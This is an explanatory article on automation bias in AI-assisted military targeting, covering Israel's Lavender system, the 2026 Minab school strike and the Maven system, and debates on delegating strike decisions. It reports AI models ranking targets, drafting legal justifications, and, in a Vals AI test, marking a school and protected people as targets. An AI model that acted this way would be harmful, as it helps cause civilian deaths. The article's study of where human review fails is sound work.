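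The 10 per cent error rate comes from the army's own check. The officers said that intelligence staff had examined several hundred names chosen by Lavender and found that about 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The army approved Lavender for general use about two weeks into the war. If the 10 per cent error rate applied to all 37,000 people, about 3,700 had no affiliation with Hamas.

This number is more useful than the "90 per cent accuracy" in the earlier base-rate calculation, because it describes the people on the list and not everyone scanned. But Hamas also governed Gaza and employed police officers and clerks, and affiliation with it does not by itself make a civilian employee a lawful target. The officers said that Lavender sometimes marked police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, and people who had received a militant's old phone. The error rate also depends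 on the score that officers require, which they reportedly changed during the war. If the staff who checked the sample relied on the same intelligence as the software, they could have marked its mistakes as correct.

One officer told Abraham he spent about 20 seconds on each name and handled dozens a day. The officers said the main check was whether the target was a man, since the armed groups had no women. This check could identify cases where a woman was using the phone, but it would miss a man who had bought a militant's phone or a policeman who shared a militant's name.

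The Israeli military denied this account, saying it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently and make sure it met the conditions of international law. The two sides disagree about both what the software does and how people used it. Some units may have done less than the rules required.

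The Gospel has drawn less dispute. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, said in 2023 that the army used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that during the fighting of May 2021 the machine produced 100 a day, half of which the army attacked. The military has said it aims for a complete match between the machine's recommendation and the human analyst's identification. They would match completely if both were always right, but also if the analyst always accepted the machine's recommendation.

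### Were the reviews hurried?

In December 2024, The Washington Post published Elizabeth Dwoskin's investigation of the Israeli military's use of AI. Her sources said Lavender's predictions had to be confirmed with intelligence from people. The army required two pieces of such intelligence before the war and lowered this to one when the war began. A soldier told her that poorly trained troops in the army's Gaza Division had sometimes attacked people without confirming the prediction.

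Kahn and colleagues write that the early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were "likely incorrect", citing the Post in a footnote. They interpret the use of Lavender as reflecting the level of confidence that human commanders had accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. The Post's account partly supports this, since requiring outside confirmation differs from glancing to see whether the target is a man.

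But it does not rule out Abraham's account. Someone can confirm a name with a single piece of intelligence very quickly, especially if that intelligence is already in the file. The attacks without any confirmation resemble what Abraham's sources described. Both journalists relied mainly on anonymous insiders, who may have served in different units or in different weeks of the war. The evidence gives reason to doubt that every review took 20 seconds, but "likely incorrect" is too strong if it means that hurried reviews did not happen.

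An officer who spends only 20 seconds on a name may be biased if he does so because he trusts the computer too much, but he could also be following a policy that requires nothing more.

### A reviewer's bias and a commander's choice

A commander who knows that one name in ten on a target list is wrong, and orders attacks on everyone listed, has accepted the deaths of the people listed by mistake in order to attack the others. That decision may be unlawful or immoral, but it is not automation bias, because he knows how accurate the machine is. The cases below are all invented, and they need different remedies.

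| What happens | What went wrong | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| An analyst sees that a phone has changed hands, but approves the target because of its high score | Automation bias in the analyst | Practice with wrong scores; judging the file before seeing the score |
| A commander believes that 90 per cent of names are correct, but the true figure is 70 | Unwarranted trust in the commander | An independent check of the names |
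| A commander knows that 10 per cent of names are wrong and allows attacks without further evidence | A decision to accept the error | Stricter rules on what an attack requires |
| An analyst follows an order to check only whether the target is a man | An inadequate procedure | A different order |

The commander's choice can affect many more people than one analyst's lapse, because he also decides how high a score puts someone on the list. Suppose the list holds the 5,000 highest-scoring people and 5 per cent of them, or 250, are wrongly marked. If he lowers the required score until the list holds 20,000 people, and the share wrongly marked rises to 15 per cent, the same software has put 3,000 people there by mistake.

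He also decides how many bystanders each strike may kill. Abraham's sources said that the army at times allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a single low-ranking militant. In another invented example, an army attacks 100 men at home from a list that is 90 per cent correct, and each strike kills four bystanders. The strikes kill 10 wrongly identified men and 400 bystanders. If better software removed nine of the ten wrong names, it would save those nine men and 36 bystanders. If the army instead kept the old software and waited for moments when each strike would kill only two bystanders, it would save 200 bystanders.

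The Israeli experiment in which military personnel approved fewer of the software's targets did not test how many civilian deaths commanders would allow. Shereshevsky, one of its designers, leaves open whether an army fighting a bitter urban war would cause much less destruction without such software, or would attack as many targets as its staff could find. He and Shany suggest constraining commanders with a legal presumption that a software-assisted strike is illegal if the civilian harm exceeds a fixed number.

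## Why was a school in Minab struck in 2026?

Tomahawk cruise missiles, not drones, destroyed an elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026. The strike is relevant to automation bias because officials who worked on the Pentagon's internal investigation said some military staff had relied too much on targeting software. An American database still listed the site as a naval facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force, years after it had become a school.

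The Pentagon has not published its findings, and the US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. Almost everything known about how planners chose the site comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously. The fullest account is Bloomberg's, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

### What the missiles hit

Weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not possess, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. A Tomahawk flies to coordinates that planners select, so the planners had to know what stood there. Nobody had to interpret people's movements on live video, as the watchers did in Uruzgan and Kabul. Officials cited by Bloomberg said that two missiles struck the building and its grounds. AP (2026),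 which reconstructed the attack from video, open sources and interviews, could not establish how many missiles hit.

The school, Shajareh Tayyebeh, mainly served families with ties to the Revolutionary Guard or other state institutions. The strike came on a Saturday, a school day in Iran. When staff heard of strikes elsewhere in the country, they phoned parents and asked them to collect their children, but the missiles hit minutes later.

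Counts of the dead vary. Outlook India's *US Strike On Iran School In Minab* reports that hospital staff estimated at least 108 bodies by the end of the day, and Iranian state media later put the toll at about 150, then 168. Airwars identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. Iranian officials have given a figure above 175.

Reports disagree about whom the figure of 168 includes. *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, cites Iran's Press TV for a total of 168 dead, including 123 children. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), from The New Arab, cites Iranian state media for 168 children and 14 teachers. Airwars' count fits the first version much better. In March, a journalist critical of Tehran objected in Fox News' *Hegseth announces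 Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) that only sources linked to the regime had confirmed any number. Airwars' later work partly addresses her objection, but nobody has published a complete, verified list of the dead.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, told Congress in May that the case was complex because the school was "located on an active IRGC cruise missile base". The Straits Times' *US probe into strike on Iran girls' school near conclusion* notes that archived copies of the school's website show it next to a Guard compound. A United Nations fact-finding mission later determined that the school was "the intended point of impact", according to Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing*. If so, the attackers misidentified the school rather than hitting it by accident while attacking the base. The school's location next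 to the base explains how it came to be labelled a military site.

### How the school stayed on file as a naval base

The school's land had once belonged to the base. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Amnesty International used satellite images to date the dividing wall to between 2013 and 2016. Bloomberg concluded from commercial images that the walls and separate entrances were finished by 2017. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had a website, and *Kako je 'veriga ubijanja' za vojaški cilj izbrala šolo*, a Slovene summary of Bloomberg's investigation, reports that it was labelled on Google Maps.

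An American intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a digital tool with no link to the official targeting database, people familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg (*U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*, Los Angeles Times). The remark never reached commanders. Other staff reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but none updated the database.

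The New York Times reported that targeting officials used seven-year-old satellite imagery that did not show the school, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. This can't be the whole explanation, because the school's wall and playground were already there in about 2019, seven years before the strike. The image may have been older or less detailed than reported, or people may have looked at it without asking whether the site was still a base.

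The targeting database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often depends on people typing in updates. In 2020 the U.S. Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, described it as "unable to meet current needs". Its more automated replacement is years behind schedule. Pentagon doctrine revised in April 2026, after the strike, still named MIDB as the authoritative source for both target lists and no-strike lists, so one uncorrected entry could put a school on a target list and keep it off a no-strike list.

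The military knew that such records went out of date. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that in the mid-2010s some targeting data for places such as Syria was 10 or 20 years old. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, intelligence staff began to update several thousand outdated targets there, and the critical ones alone took more than a year. Before the war with Iran, analysts ran out of time to update everything, according to The New Arab's summary of a CNN report.

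### From the database to the first day's targets

In late February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening assault to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Guard's navy was a high priority for Central Command, and staff entered the Minab site, with its old classification, into the Maven Smart System along with other potential targets. The site was among the system's recommended targets for the first day, people involved in the investigation told the Los Angeles Times.

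By then, Maven had grown from a video detector into a system that also proposes targets. According to Defense One (2026), Maven cross-references public information with classified military databases to identify potential targets, matches weapons to them and assesses the damage. Military Times adds that Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, ranked targets within Maven by strategic importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes. Ranking a target is a different task from checking that it exists. A Guard naval base near the Strait of Hormuz would deserve a high rank, and the ranking would not show that the base had become a school.

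People still reviewed the proposal before the strike. According to the Slovene summary, they had to answer whether the target was lawful, whether there was enough intelligence, and whether they had taken reasonable steps to reduce the danger to civilians. They answered yes to all three questions. Investigators found that people all along the chain were highly confident that the site was a Guard facility. But if the reviewers all relied on the same database entry, their agreement added no evidence beyond that entry.

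Commanders can also order target vetting, an optional step in which officials check whether the intelligence is accurate and review any new images or disagreement about what a site is. One former senior intelligence official said it would be "unthinkable" to skip this step for the opening day of a campaign. The Los Angeles Times reported that Central Command vetted targets before the war. If the Minab site was among them, officials failed to connect it with the analyst's remark.

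A long target list can contain several errors even if each entry is very likely to be right. If 99.5 per cent of entries (an invented figure) described their sites correctly, a list of 1,000 targets would still contain about five wrong ones. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. At the same error rate, about 65 of those targets would be wrongly described.

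### Did staff rely too much on Maven?

Officials involved in the investigation said some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale information or contradictions in the intelligence behind a target. They couldn't explain where this expectation came from. Maven gave these staff no reason to stop, and the target went forward.

This resembles an omission error, like the one in the first section's invented case, where the lawyer took the lack of a warning to mean that no clinic was nearby. It also fits the weak form of automation bias that Jovchevski and colleagues describe, because a web search or a recent satellite image would have given the planners strong reason to doubt that the site was a base.

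This could have happened without a software malfunction. A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence. The spokesperson also said that nothing showed its software to be at fault, and no public evidence contradicts that. Two people familiar with the company's Pentagon contracts said that the government has primary responsibility for the data, but that users of such tools often come to understand them differently from what the contract says. If Maven had no function for catching outdated records, the lack of a warning about the school was not evidence that its record was current, and the staff who found it reassuring were mistaken.

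Three of CNN's sources said that the platform on which the Pentagon develops targets contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials repeatedly ignored them for the sake of "expediency". If so, the officials did not make an omission error, because they overrode a warning.

| What may have happened | Kind of error | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Staff skipped a check because they expected Maven to warn them | Omission error | Officials on the inquiry, speaking to Bloomberg |
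| Staff saw warnings about old intelligence and went ahead | Haste, or a habit of dismissing warnings | Three sources speaking to CNN |
| Staff believed the database and would have done so without Maven | Trust in a stale record | Reviews after 2019 that left the entry unchanged |

These accounts could all be true, because dozens of people handled the target list at different stages and perhaps in different programs. Staff who prepared the entries may have clicked past the age warnings, and staff who later saw the targets in Maven may have assumed that any serious problem would have shown up by then. If a large share of the Iranian records were out of date, the warnings would have appeared too often to help anyone decide which sites to check first. Volunteers in the drone experiments by Dixon and Wickens also responded less well to warnings after false alarms.

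Other commentators attribute the strike to old data and haste, and give AI no special role. Former military officials told Semafor that "humans — not AI — are to blame", according to Military Times. Gândul's *AI nu a fost responsabil pentru atacul asupra școlii din Iran* (2026), a Romanian summary of a Guardian article, criticises the press for concentrating on Claude and attributes the strike to a neglected database and the pursuit of speed. Orenstein's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026) also treats the strike as an intelligence failure.

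The earlier reviews are good evidence for this view. Several people looked at the building after 2019, when no war was about to start, and still left the wrong classification in place. The Guard's navy was also such a high priority that a shorter list drawn up by hand might well have included the same site. Stale data and haste are therefore enough to explain how the strike could have happened. The public evidence does not show that the strike would have been avoided without Maven.

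But the haste and the software are hard to separate. Staff used to spend hours listing proposed targets and assessing how each served the operation's aims. With Maven, much of that work took minutes. Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that adding large language models had raised the number of targets the system could process from about 1,000 to 5,000 a day, and that people's ability to cross-check was eroding. Staff could have used the time saved to look at recent images, but they had a much longer list and a deadline. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) argues that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence, but that it can amplify existing failures by changing the conditions in which people make judgments. The present evidence supports that claim better than it supports saying that AI chose the school or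 that it had nothing to do with the strike.

A person's approval of the strike would not rule out automation bias, which affects people who still make the decision themselves. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). He is probably right, and The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026) also finds no evidence that software acted alone.

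### The civilian-protection staff

After the Kabul strike of August 2021, the Biden administration built up a Pentagon programme to prevent civilian harm. Its 2022 strategy called for staff to map where civilians were and analyse the risks to them before an attack. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025, when Hegseth made "lethality" a priority.

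People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that Hegseth's cuts had removed about 90 per cent of the posts across several teams and left fewer than 20 people. This is consistent with the roughly 166 people the Pentagon had hired under the plan. Zhang (2026) had already reported in July, in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, that Central Command's own team had shrunk from ten people to one.

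Officials involved in the investigation said that no member of these teams reviewed the Minab site before the strike. They attributed this to the cuts and to a separate decision to keep the group out of planning and operations. The review had become routine but, like target vetting, it was not mandatory.

Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the previous year. That claim covers many strikes, though, and Bloomberg's account doesn't establish whether a review would have raised questions about the strike on the school. Even the original team of ten would have had about 100 targets each if it had tried to cover the first day's list. But it could have started with sites in or near towns, and anyone mapping the civilians around this site would have had good reason to consult a public map. The reviewers'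 job was to find out who lived, worked or studied at a site, so they were less likely than the targeting staff to stop at a record that listed it as a base.

### What Central Command changed

After the strike, Palantir added the kind of check to Maven that some staff thought it already had. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new functions re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for facts that would disqualify it and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. The person said the functions had already caught some anomalies, but didn't say how many or estimate how many the functions had missed.

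Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises another Bloomberg report. Maven now helps analysts judge whether a building has a military or a civilian use. Planners draw on more public information about civilian activity, and Central Command has tightened the procedure for updating planned targets before anyone authorises a strike. Some defence officials still worry that outdated intelligence could lead to a similar error.

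A program that compares each target with public maps is well suited to catching a mistake like the one in Minab, where information online correctly showed what the building was. It will help less where no public source shows what a building is, or where a family has moved into a house that belonged to a fighter.

The new check also gives staff a better reason to trust targets that Maven doesn't flag, which could make them look less carefully themselves. In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 proposed targets rest on outdated intelligence, and human reviewers find half of them, so 10 get through. If software finds 60 per cent first and the reviewers still find half of the rest, only 4 get through. If the reviewers stop looking, 8 get through, which is still fewer than without the software. But if the software finds only 40 per cent and the reviewers stop looking, 12 get through. Central Command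 would need to test the software on records that it knows to be wrong, and test its staff on the ones that the software misses.

Maven cannot correct the authoritative database by itself. If the software flags a site and a planner only drops it from that day's list, the wrong entry stays in the database for the next planner. Similarly, the analyst's 2019 remark recorded the change in one place but left the old classification in another.

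### The UN finding and the unpublished inquiry

In September 2026 the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran reported that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime in Minab. The mission found that the school was clearly recognisable as civilian and saw no evidence of military use. It said the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the 18-page report is not binding and also covers a strike in Lamerd that killed 22 people.

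"Reasonable grounds to believe" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. A commander has to take feasible steps to verify a target whether it comes from a person or from software, so that duty doesn't depend on how far Maven was to blame. A White House spokeswoman dismissed the finding, saying that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

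The Pentagon's inquiry has moved slowly. Reuters reported on 5 March that an initial review had found American forces likely responsible. Hegseth then announced a formal investigation under a general from outside Central Command and promised to share the truth "when we have it". A person familiar with the investigators' work told Bloomberg that they submitted it in April. Cooper said in May that the inquiry was nearing its end, and he later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, according to The Yeshiva World. Trump said in July that he doubted anyone could ever say what had happened. The same month, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that a group of Democratic senators wanted the findings within a week.

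CNN's sources said the Pentagon had also delayed a standard intelligence review of the strike. According to Sputnik's *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026), which relays the CNN report, the first two phases of the damage assessment confirmed within a week that American forces had hit the school. The Pentagon had not authorised the third phase, which was meant to identify the causes. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which usually carries out that phase, is also responsible for the database that held the wrong entry, so it would partly have been examining its own work.

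In October, people familiar with the plans said that senior Pentagon officials intended to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* adds that the House and Senate defence bills both contained language to force its release. The Pentagon had not published it by 23 October, and there is no sign that it has since. On 22 November, Sputnik reported that Iran had begun legal action in the United States and four European countries over the strike.

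The unpublished report could settle the conflict between Bloomberg's and CNN's accounts. Records from the planning software could show which warnings appeared for the Minab site, who dismissed them, and whether anyone opened a recent image before approving the strike.

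## What follows for letting software decide on an attack?

After the Minab strike, Central Command added checks to the Maven software and left the decision to attack with people. But if people tend to accept what software gives them, an army could instead conclude that the software should decide. Roboticists and lawyers were arguing about whether it should long before any army had software like Maven, and the evidence since then bears on both sides' predictions.

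### The case for delegation

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, made the best-known case for letting software decide on an attack in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He argued that robots could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, though he didn't claim they would be faultless. A robot has no life to protect, so it can hold fire until the target is clear, and it doesn't get frightened, angry or tired. Arkin also expected robots to avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people fit new information to the story they expect, and he gave the *Vincennes* as an example. His design included an "ethical governor" that would block any attack that broke the rules written into it. He wanted such machines only for narrow missions and favoured a moratorium until they met the standard.

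In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), the American law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman opposed a ban on these weapons, partly because it could lead to more civilian deaths if machines turned out to be more accurate than soldiers.

A newer argument is that human approval adds little. Kahn writes that a "human-in-the-loop" requirement creates a false sense of security, since a person in front of a machine doesn't automatically make it safer. She adds that armed forces have never routinely required human control of every tool, and that requiring it can overload people already under stress. Kahn puts her hope in better training and testing, and doesn't propose removing people from strike decisions. But anyone who accepts her premise and doubts that training works has a reason to let software decide.

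### Would software avoid the crews' mistakes?

The Predator crew that misread the Uruzgan convoy was in Nevada and in no danger, which is one of the advantages Arkin expected robots to have. The crew was afraid for the soldiers on the ground, which is why the pilot called it "conservative" to treat an ambiguous movement as an attack. Software would not feel that fear, but someone would have to tell it how much risk to the soldiers justifies how much risk of killing civilians. An officer who thought like the pilot would set it to attack early.

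The *Vincennes* case supports Arkin better, because a program that used the altitude Aegis recorded would not have reported a climbing airliner as descending. The program might still have made other mistakes, because the crew had also picked up a military identification code. Fear also played no part when Patriot's software misidentified a friendly jet fifteen years later.

Software can also avoid the crudest form of confirmation bias. If fighters and travellers are equally likely to pray at dawn, a well-built program leaves its estimate unchanged no matter how often it detects people praying. This requires accurate figures for how fighters and civilians behave, which the program usually learns from cases that people have already labelled. A program trained on the records of Operation Haymaker, which counted unidentified dead men as enemies by default, would learn that men who resemble them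 are enemies. It would then apply the analysts' assumption consistently, and an investigator could not trace its judgments to an expectation or mood of its own.

Some of Arkin's evidence concerned cruelty more than error. He cited a 2006 Army survey of American troops in Iraq, in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. A machine has no desire for revenge, and the record of mistaken drone strikes does not weaken that part of his case. But the absence of that desire is little evidence that software would recognise an aid worker in a white Corolla.

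### The same data, used faster

Software that replaces an analyst has to work from the same video, intercepts and old files. It can compare far more of them, which helps when one already contains the right answer, as in Minab, where a public map labelled the school. But comparing them won't show who is carrying a phone if nobody has recorded it.

In Opinio Juris, Taylor Kate Woodcock and Jessica Dorsey argue that the greater danger is speed, because software can turn outdated intelligence into attacks faster than anyone can check it. They cite reports that American forces attacked about 5,000 targets in 96 hours, of which Grok, xAI's AI model, generated 2,000, and that the Pentagon hopes to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour. At that rate, reviewing each target for ten minutes would take about 167 people working around the clock. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands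 of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran.

The records behind such lists may be incomplete and out of date. Woodcock and Dorsey cite a former target analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, who said in a documentary that the rules required staff to revalidate developed targets every three to five years. He said analysts had fully developed only a small fraction of the hundreds of thousands of potential targets in Iran, and updated even those too slowly. This is one person's account, but it fits what officials told reporters about the database.

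Software also repeats its mistakes. An analyst who wrongly thinks that changing phones is a sign of militancy will misjudge the people whose files he handles, while a program with the same rule will misjudge everyone in the territory who shares a phone. But one correction to the program can stop the error everywhere, whereas Larry Lewis found American units making the same human mistakes for twenty years. Whether software does better in the long run depends on how soon somebody notices the error, which may take a long time because armies seldom learn whom they have killed.

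The objection that software has no grasp of context is stronger for some targets than for others. An active radar emits a signal that few civilian objects resemble, and armies have long had weapons that search for such signals and attack without further approval. A tank is also fairly distinctive. But a fighter out of uniform may look exactly like his neighbour, and identifying him can depend on knowing why he is digging or where he is going. People fail at this too, as the Kunar soldiers did when they took girls cutting grass for fighters. But a person who is unsure can send someone to look or ask what else the diggers might be doing, while an autonomous weapon can do only what its designers foresaw.

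Woodcock and Dorsey reject the question of whether AI outperforms people, because people and software produce the outcome together. They are right about decision-support systems, but an army considering full delegation still has to compare software alone with software plus a competent reviewer.

### What a reviewer is worth

In an invented example, software proposes 1,000 targets, 900 correct and 100 wrong. An independent reviewer, who checks each proposal against separate evidence, rejects 70 per cent of the wrong targets, so 30 get through. A deferential reviewer rejects 20 per cent of them, so 80 get through. The independent reviewer also rejects 10 per cent of the correct targets, and the deferential reviewer rejects 5 per cent. A reviewer who rejected 20 per cent of the proposals at random would let through about as many wrong targets as the deferential reviewer, but would reject about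 180 correct ones instead of 45.

| Who reviews the 1,000 proposals | Wrong targets attacked | Correct targets rejected | Share of attacks that are wrong | Correct targets lost per wrong attack prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 0 | 10% | – |
| Independent reviewer | 30 | 90 | 3.6% | 1.3 |
| Deferential reviewer | 80 | 45 | 8.6% | 2.3 |
| Reviewer who rejects at random | 80 | 180 | 10% | 9 |

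The argument that human approval adds little applies to a reviewer who defers to the software, but removing even that reviewer would raise the number of wrong attacks from 80 to 100. Replacing him with an independent reviewer would lower it from 80 to 30. The weakness of present reviews is therefore at least as good a reason to improve them as to abolish them.

Now suppose the software proposes 10,000 targets and 10 per cent are still wrong. If the army hires enough reviewers to work as carefully as before, 300 wrong targets get through. If the same staff have a tenth of the time for each file and begin to defer to the software, 800 get through, almost 27 times the original 30. With deferential reviewers, the software's error rate would have to fall below 0.4 per cent to get back to 30. The army could also have its staff review 1,000 proposals properly and attack only targets they have reviewed.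 The number of attacks would then depend on how much staff can review, a limit that armies buy targeting software largely to escape.

As software improves, review rejects more correct targets for each wrong attack it prevents. If only 10 of the 1,000 proposals are wrong, the same independent reviewer prevents 7 wrong attacks and rejects 99 correct targets, or about 14 for each wrong attack prevented. Whether this is justified depends on what happens to a rejected target. A man who lives at a known address will probably still be there next week, so rejecting the target only amounts to asking for more evidence. A missile heading for a ship has to be stopped immediately, which is why navies let automatic guns fire at missiles unless somebody intervenes. Delay also matters on a battlefield, where a fighter who escapes may kill someone within the hour.

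Adding reviewers helps only if they have separate evidence. A second reviewer who independently catches 70 per cent of the remaining errors would reduce the 30 wrong attacks to 9, though the two reviewers together would reject 171 correct targets. If the second reviewer read the same file and made the same mistakes, as the reviewers of the Minab target seem to have done, there would still be 30 wrong attacks.

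These figures are based on the assumption that a person has to review every proposal in the same way. An army could instead let software decide some cases and give people more time to review the others.

### Automating the confident cases

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how to divide cases between people and an AI, using fact-checking tasks with known answers. In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements from Wikipedia as true or false. The screen showed OpenAI's GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that a statement was true. Participants could search online, but the AI could not. Participants earned money for correct answers and were told the right answer after each judgment.

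The researchers calibrated the probabilities by comparing the model's raw scores with the known answers and correcting the scores. This meant that, of the statements marked 80 per cent likely to be true, about 80 per cent were true.

Their method uses a single curve, V(x), which gives the probability that a person judges a statement correctly after seeing the AI's probability x that it is true. A computer that follows the AI is right with probability x when it answers "true" and 1 − x when it answers "false", so its best accuracy is the larger of the two. It is better to automate where V(x) is lower than that, because the person makes the result worse, and to let the person decide where V(x) is higher.

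When the AI gave a probability of 50 per cent, which is no better than a coin toss, people were right 62 per cent of the time. When it gave a probability below 33 or above 69 per cent, people did worse than if they had followed it. They put too much weight on their own impressions and overruled good advice too often. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29 per cent were true. They also spent about 40 per cent less time on a statement when the AI's answer was certain than when it was uncertain.

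The researchers used the curve to predict the accuracy of different arrangements:

| Who decides | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI | 67.3% |
| The AI, in every case | 73.3% |
| People, after seeing the AI's probability | 73.5% |
| The AI if confident; otherwise people without its help | 74.8% |
| The AI if confident; otherwise people who see its probability | 75.1% |

A second experiment with new participants tested all of these except full automation, along with a simplified traffic-light version of the advice. Every result came within 1.6 percentage points of the prediction. The last two arrangements did best, and the difference between them was too small to detect. Most of the benefit came from giving each case to the person or the AI, whichever was better at it, and showing people the AI's opinion on the hard cases added almost nothing.

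This is better evidence for delegation than the experiments in which people followed random advice, because human review lowered accuracy under good conditions. In their August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues also estimate what would happen if the newer GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-4o. The best arrangement would still send a substantial share of statements to people, but it would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide them all.

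The gains are modest, however, and the task favours the AI, whose training may have included the articles that the statements came from. An AI judging a strike would lack that advantage, because no text records whether a particular man in a courtyard belongs to an armed group.

To use the same arrangement in war, an army would first need calibrated confidence, meaning that about 95 per cent of the men its software rates as 95 per cent likely to be fighters would have to be fighters. Agarwal and colleagues regard calibration as a fairly weak requirement, because anyone with a sample of known answers can correct the scores. In targeting, those answers are missing. To get them, the army would have to take a random sample of the people on its lists, including people it never attacked, and find out who they were from sources the software had not used. It would have to repeat this work when the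 war moved to another district or the enemy changed its habits. The researchers say recalibrating can handle slow changes, but an armed group that learns which signs the software uses can change its behaviour within days.

Bad records are a greater danger still, because they can lead software to give a wrong answer with high confidence. A program that relied on the American database would have identified the Minab site as a naval base with near certainty. If software decided the high-confidence cases and people reviewed only the rest, no person would have reviewed that one.

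Fact-checkers can also treat both kinds of mistake as equally bad. But an army that thinks attacking one civilian is as bad as letting 20 fighters go should attack only people who are at least 95 per cent likely to be fighters. If it attacked people who were 69 per cent likely to be fighters, the level at which the experiment handed statements to the computer, 31 of every 100 people attacked would be civilians. The method can give one mistake more weight than the other, but somebody has to choose the weights.

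Killing a civilian by mistake is worse than letting a fighter escape, which also suggests automating only the decision to spare a target. Software could remove a target from the list by itself when it rates a site as very likely a school or a person as very likely a civilian, while a person still approves every attack. Mistaken removals would let some fighters escape but would not kill anyone whom people had meant to spare. As with Maven's new checks, reviewers might become less careful, so the army would still have to test them.

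### A test on images of the Minab school

In November 2026 the American evaluation company Vals AI published *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons*, a test of commercial AI models on a related task. Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov gave models from eight companies satellite and drone images and asked them to mark military targets. The satellite images showed the area in Minab where the school stands beside the Guard compound.

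The photographs were taken in 2024 and 2025, years after the wall between the school and the compound was built. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* reports that the researchers counted an answer as marking the school if the model placed a point inside the building's outline or drew a box over it. Each model had 32 attempts. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 22 of them (69 per cent), more often than any other model, and that OpenAI's models never marked it. Models from Google, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek also sometimes marked civilian objects.

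The drone images, most of them computer-generated, showed a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine. The models often marked as targets people and vehicles that the law of war protects: civilians, ambulances, and soldiers who were surrendering or too badly hurt to fight.

Investigators of the real strike pointed to old data, but Claude marked the school on recent pictures. Newer images alone might therefore not have prevented the mistake if no person had reviewed them. All 32 attempts concern one site, so they measure how consistently a model makes a particular error, and the 69 per cent is not a general error rate. The count of wrong marks also doesn't show how many real military buildings each model found, since a model could avoid marking the school by marking nothing at all.

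Vals AI acknowledges that the test was not designed to measure how accurately the models pick targets, whether their choices would be lawful in war, or how they would perform inside the American military. The researchers had no access to the versions that companies supply to governments, and they didn't ask the models to decide on strikes. Their results don't establish that Claude or any other model caused the strike in February.

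Anthropic told reporters that the examples in the report were "very clearly against our rules" and that it bans users who do such things. Its spokesperson said the test assessed Claude's image recognition, not its competence or involvement in any real military operation. The company was already developing further safeguards. International Business Times UK also quotes the spokesperson as saying that current frontier models "are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", even for authorised users. A company that wants to sell AI has little reason to understate what such models can do, though it may also want to limit its liability.

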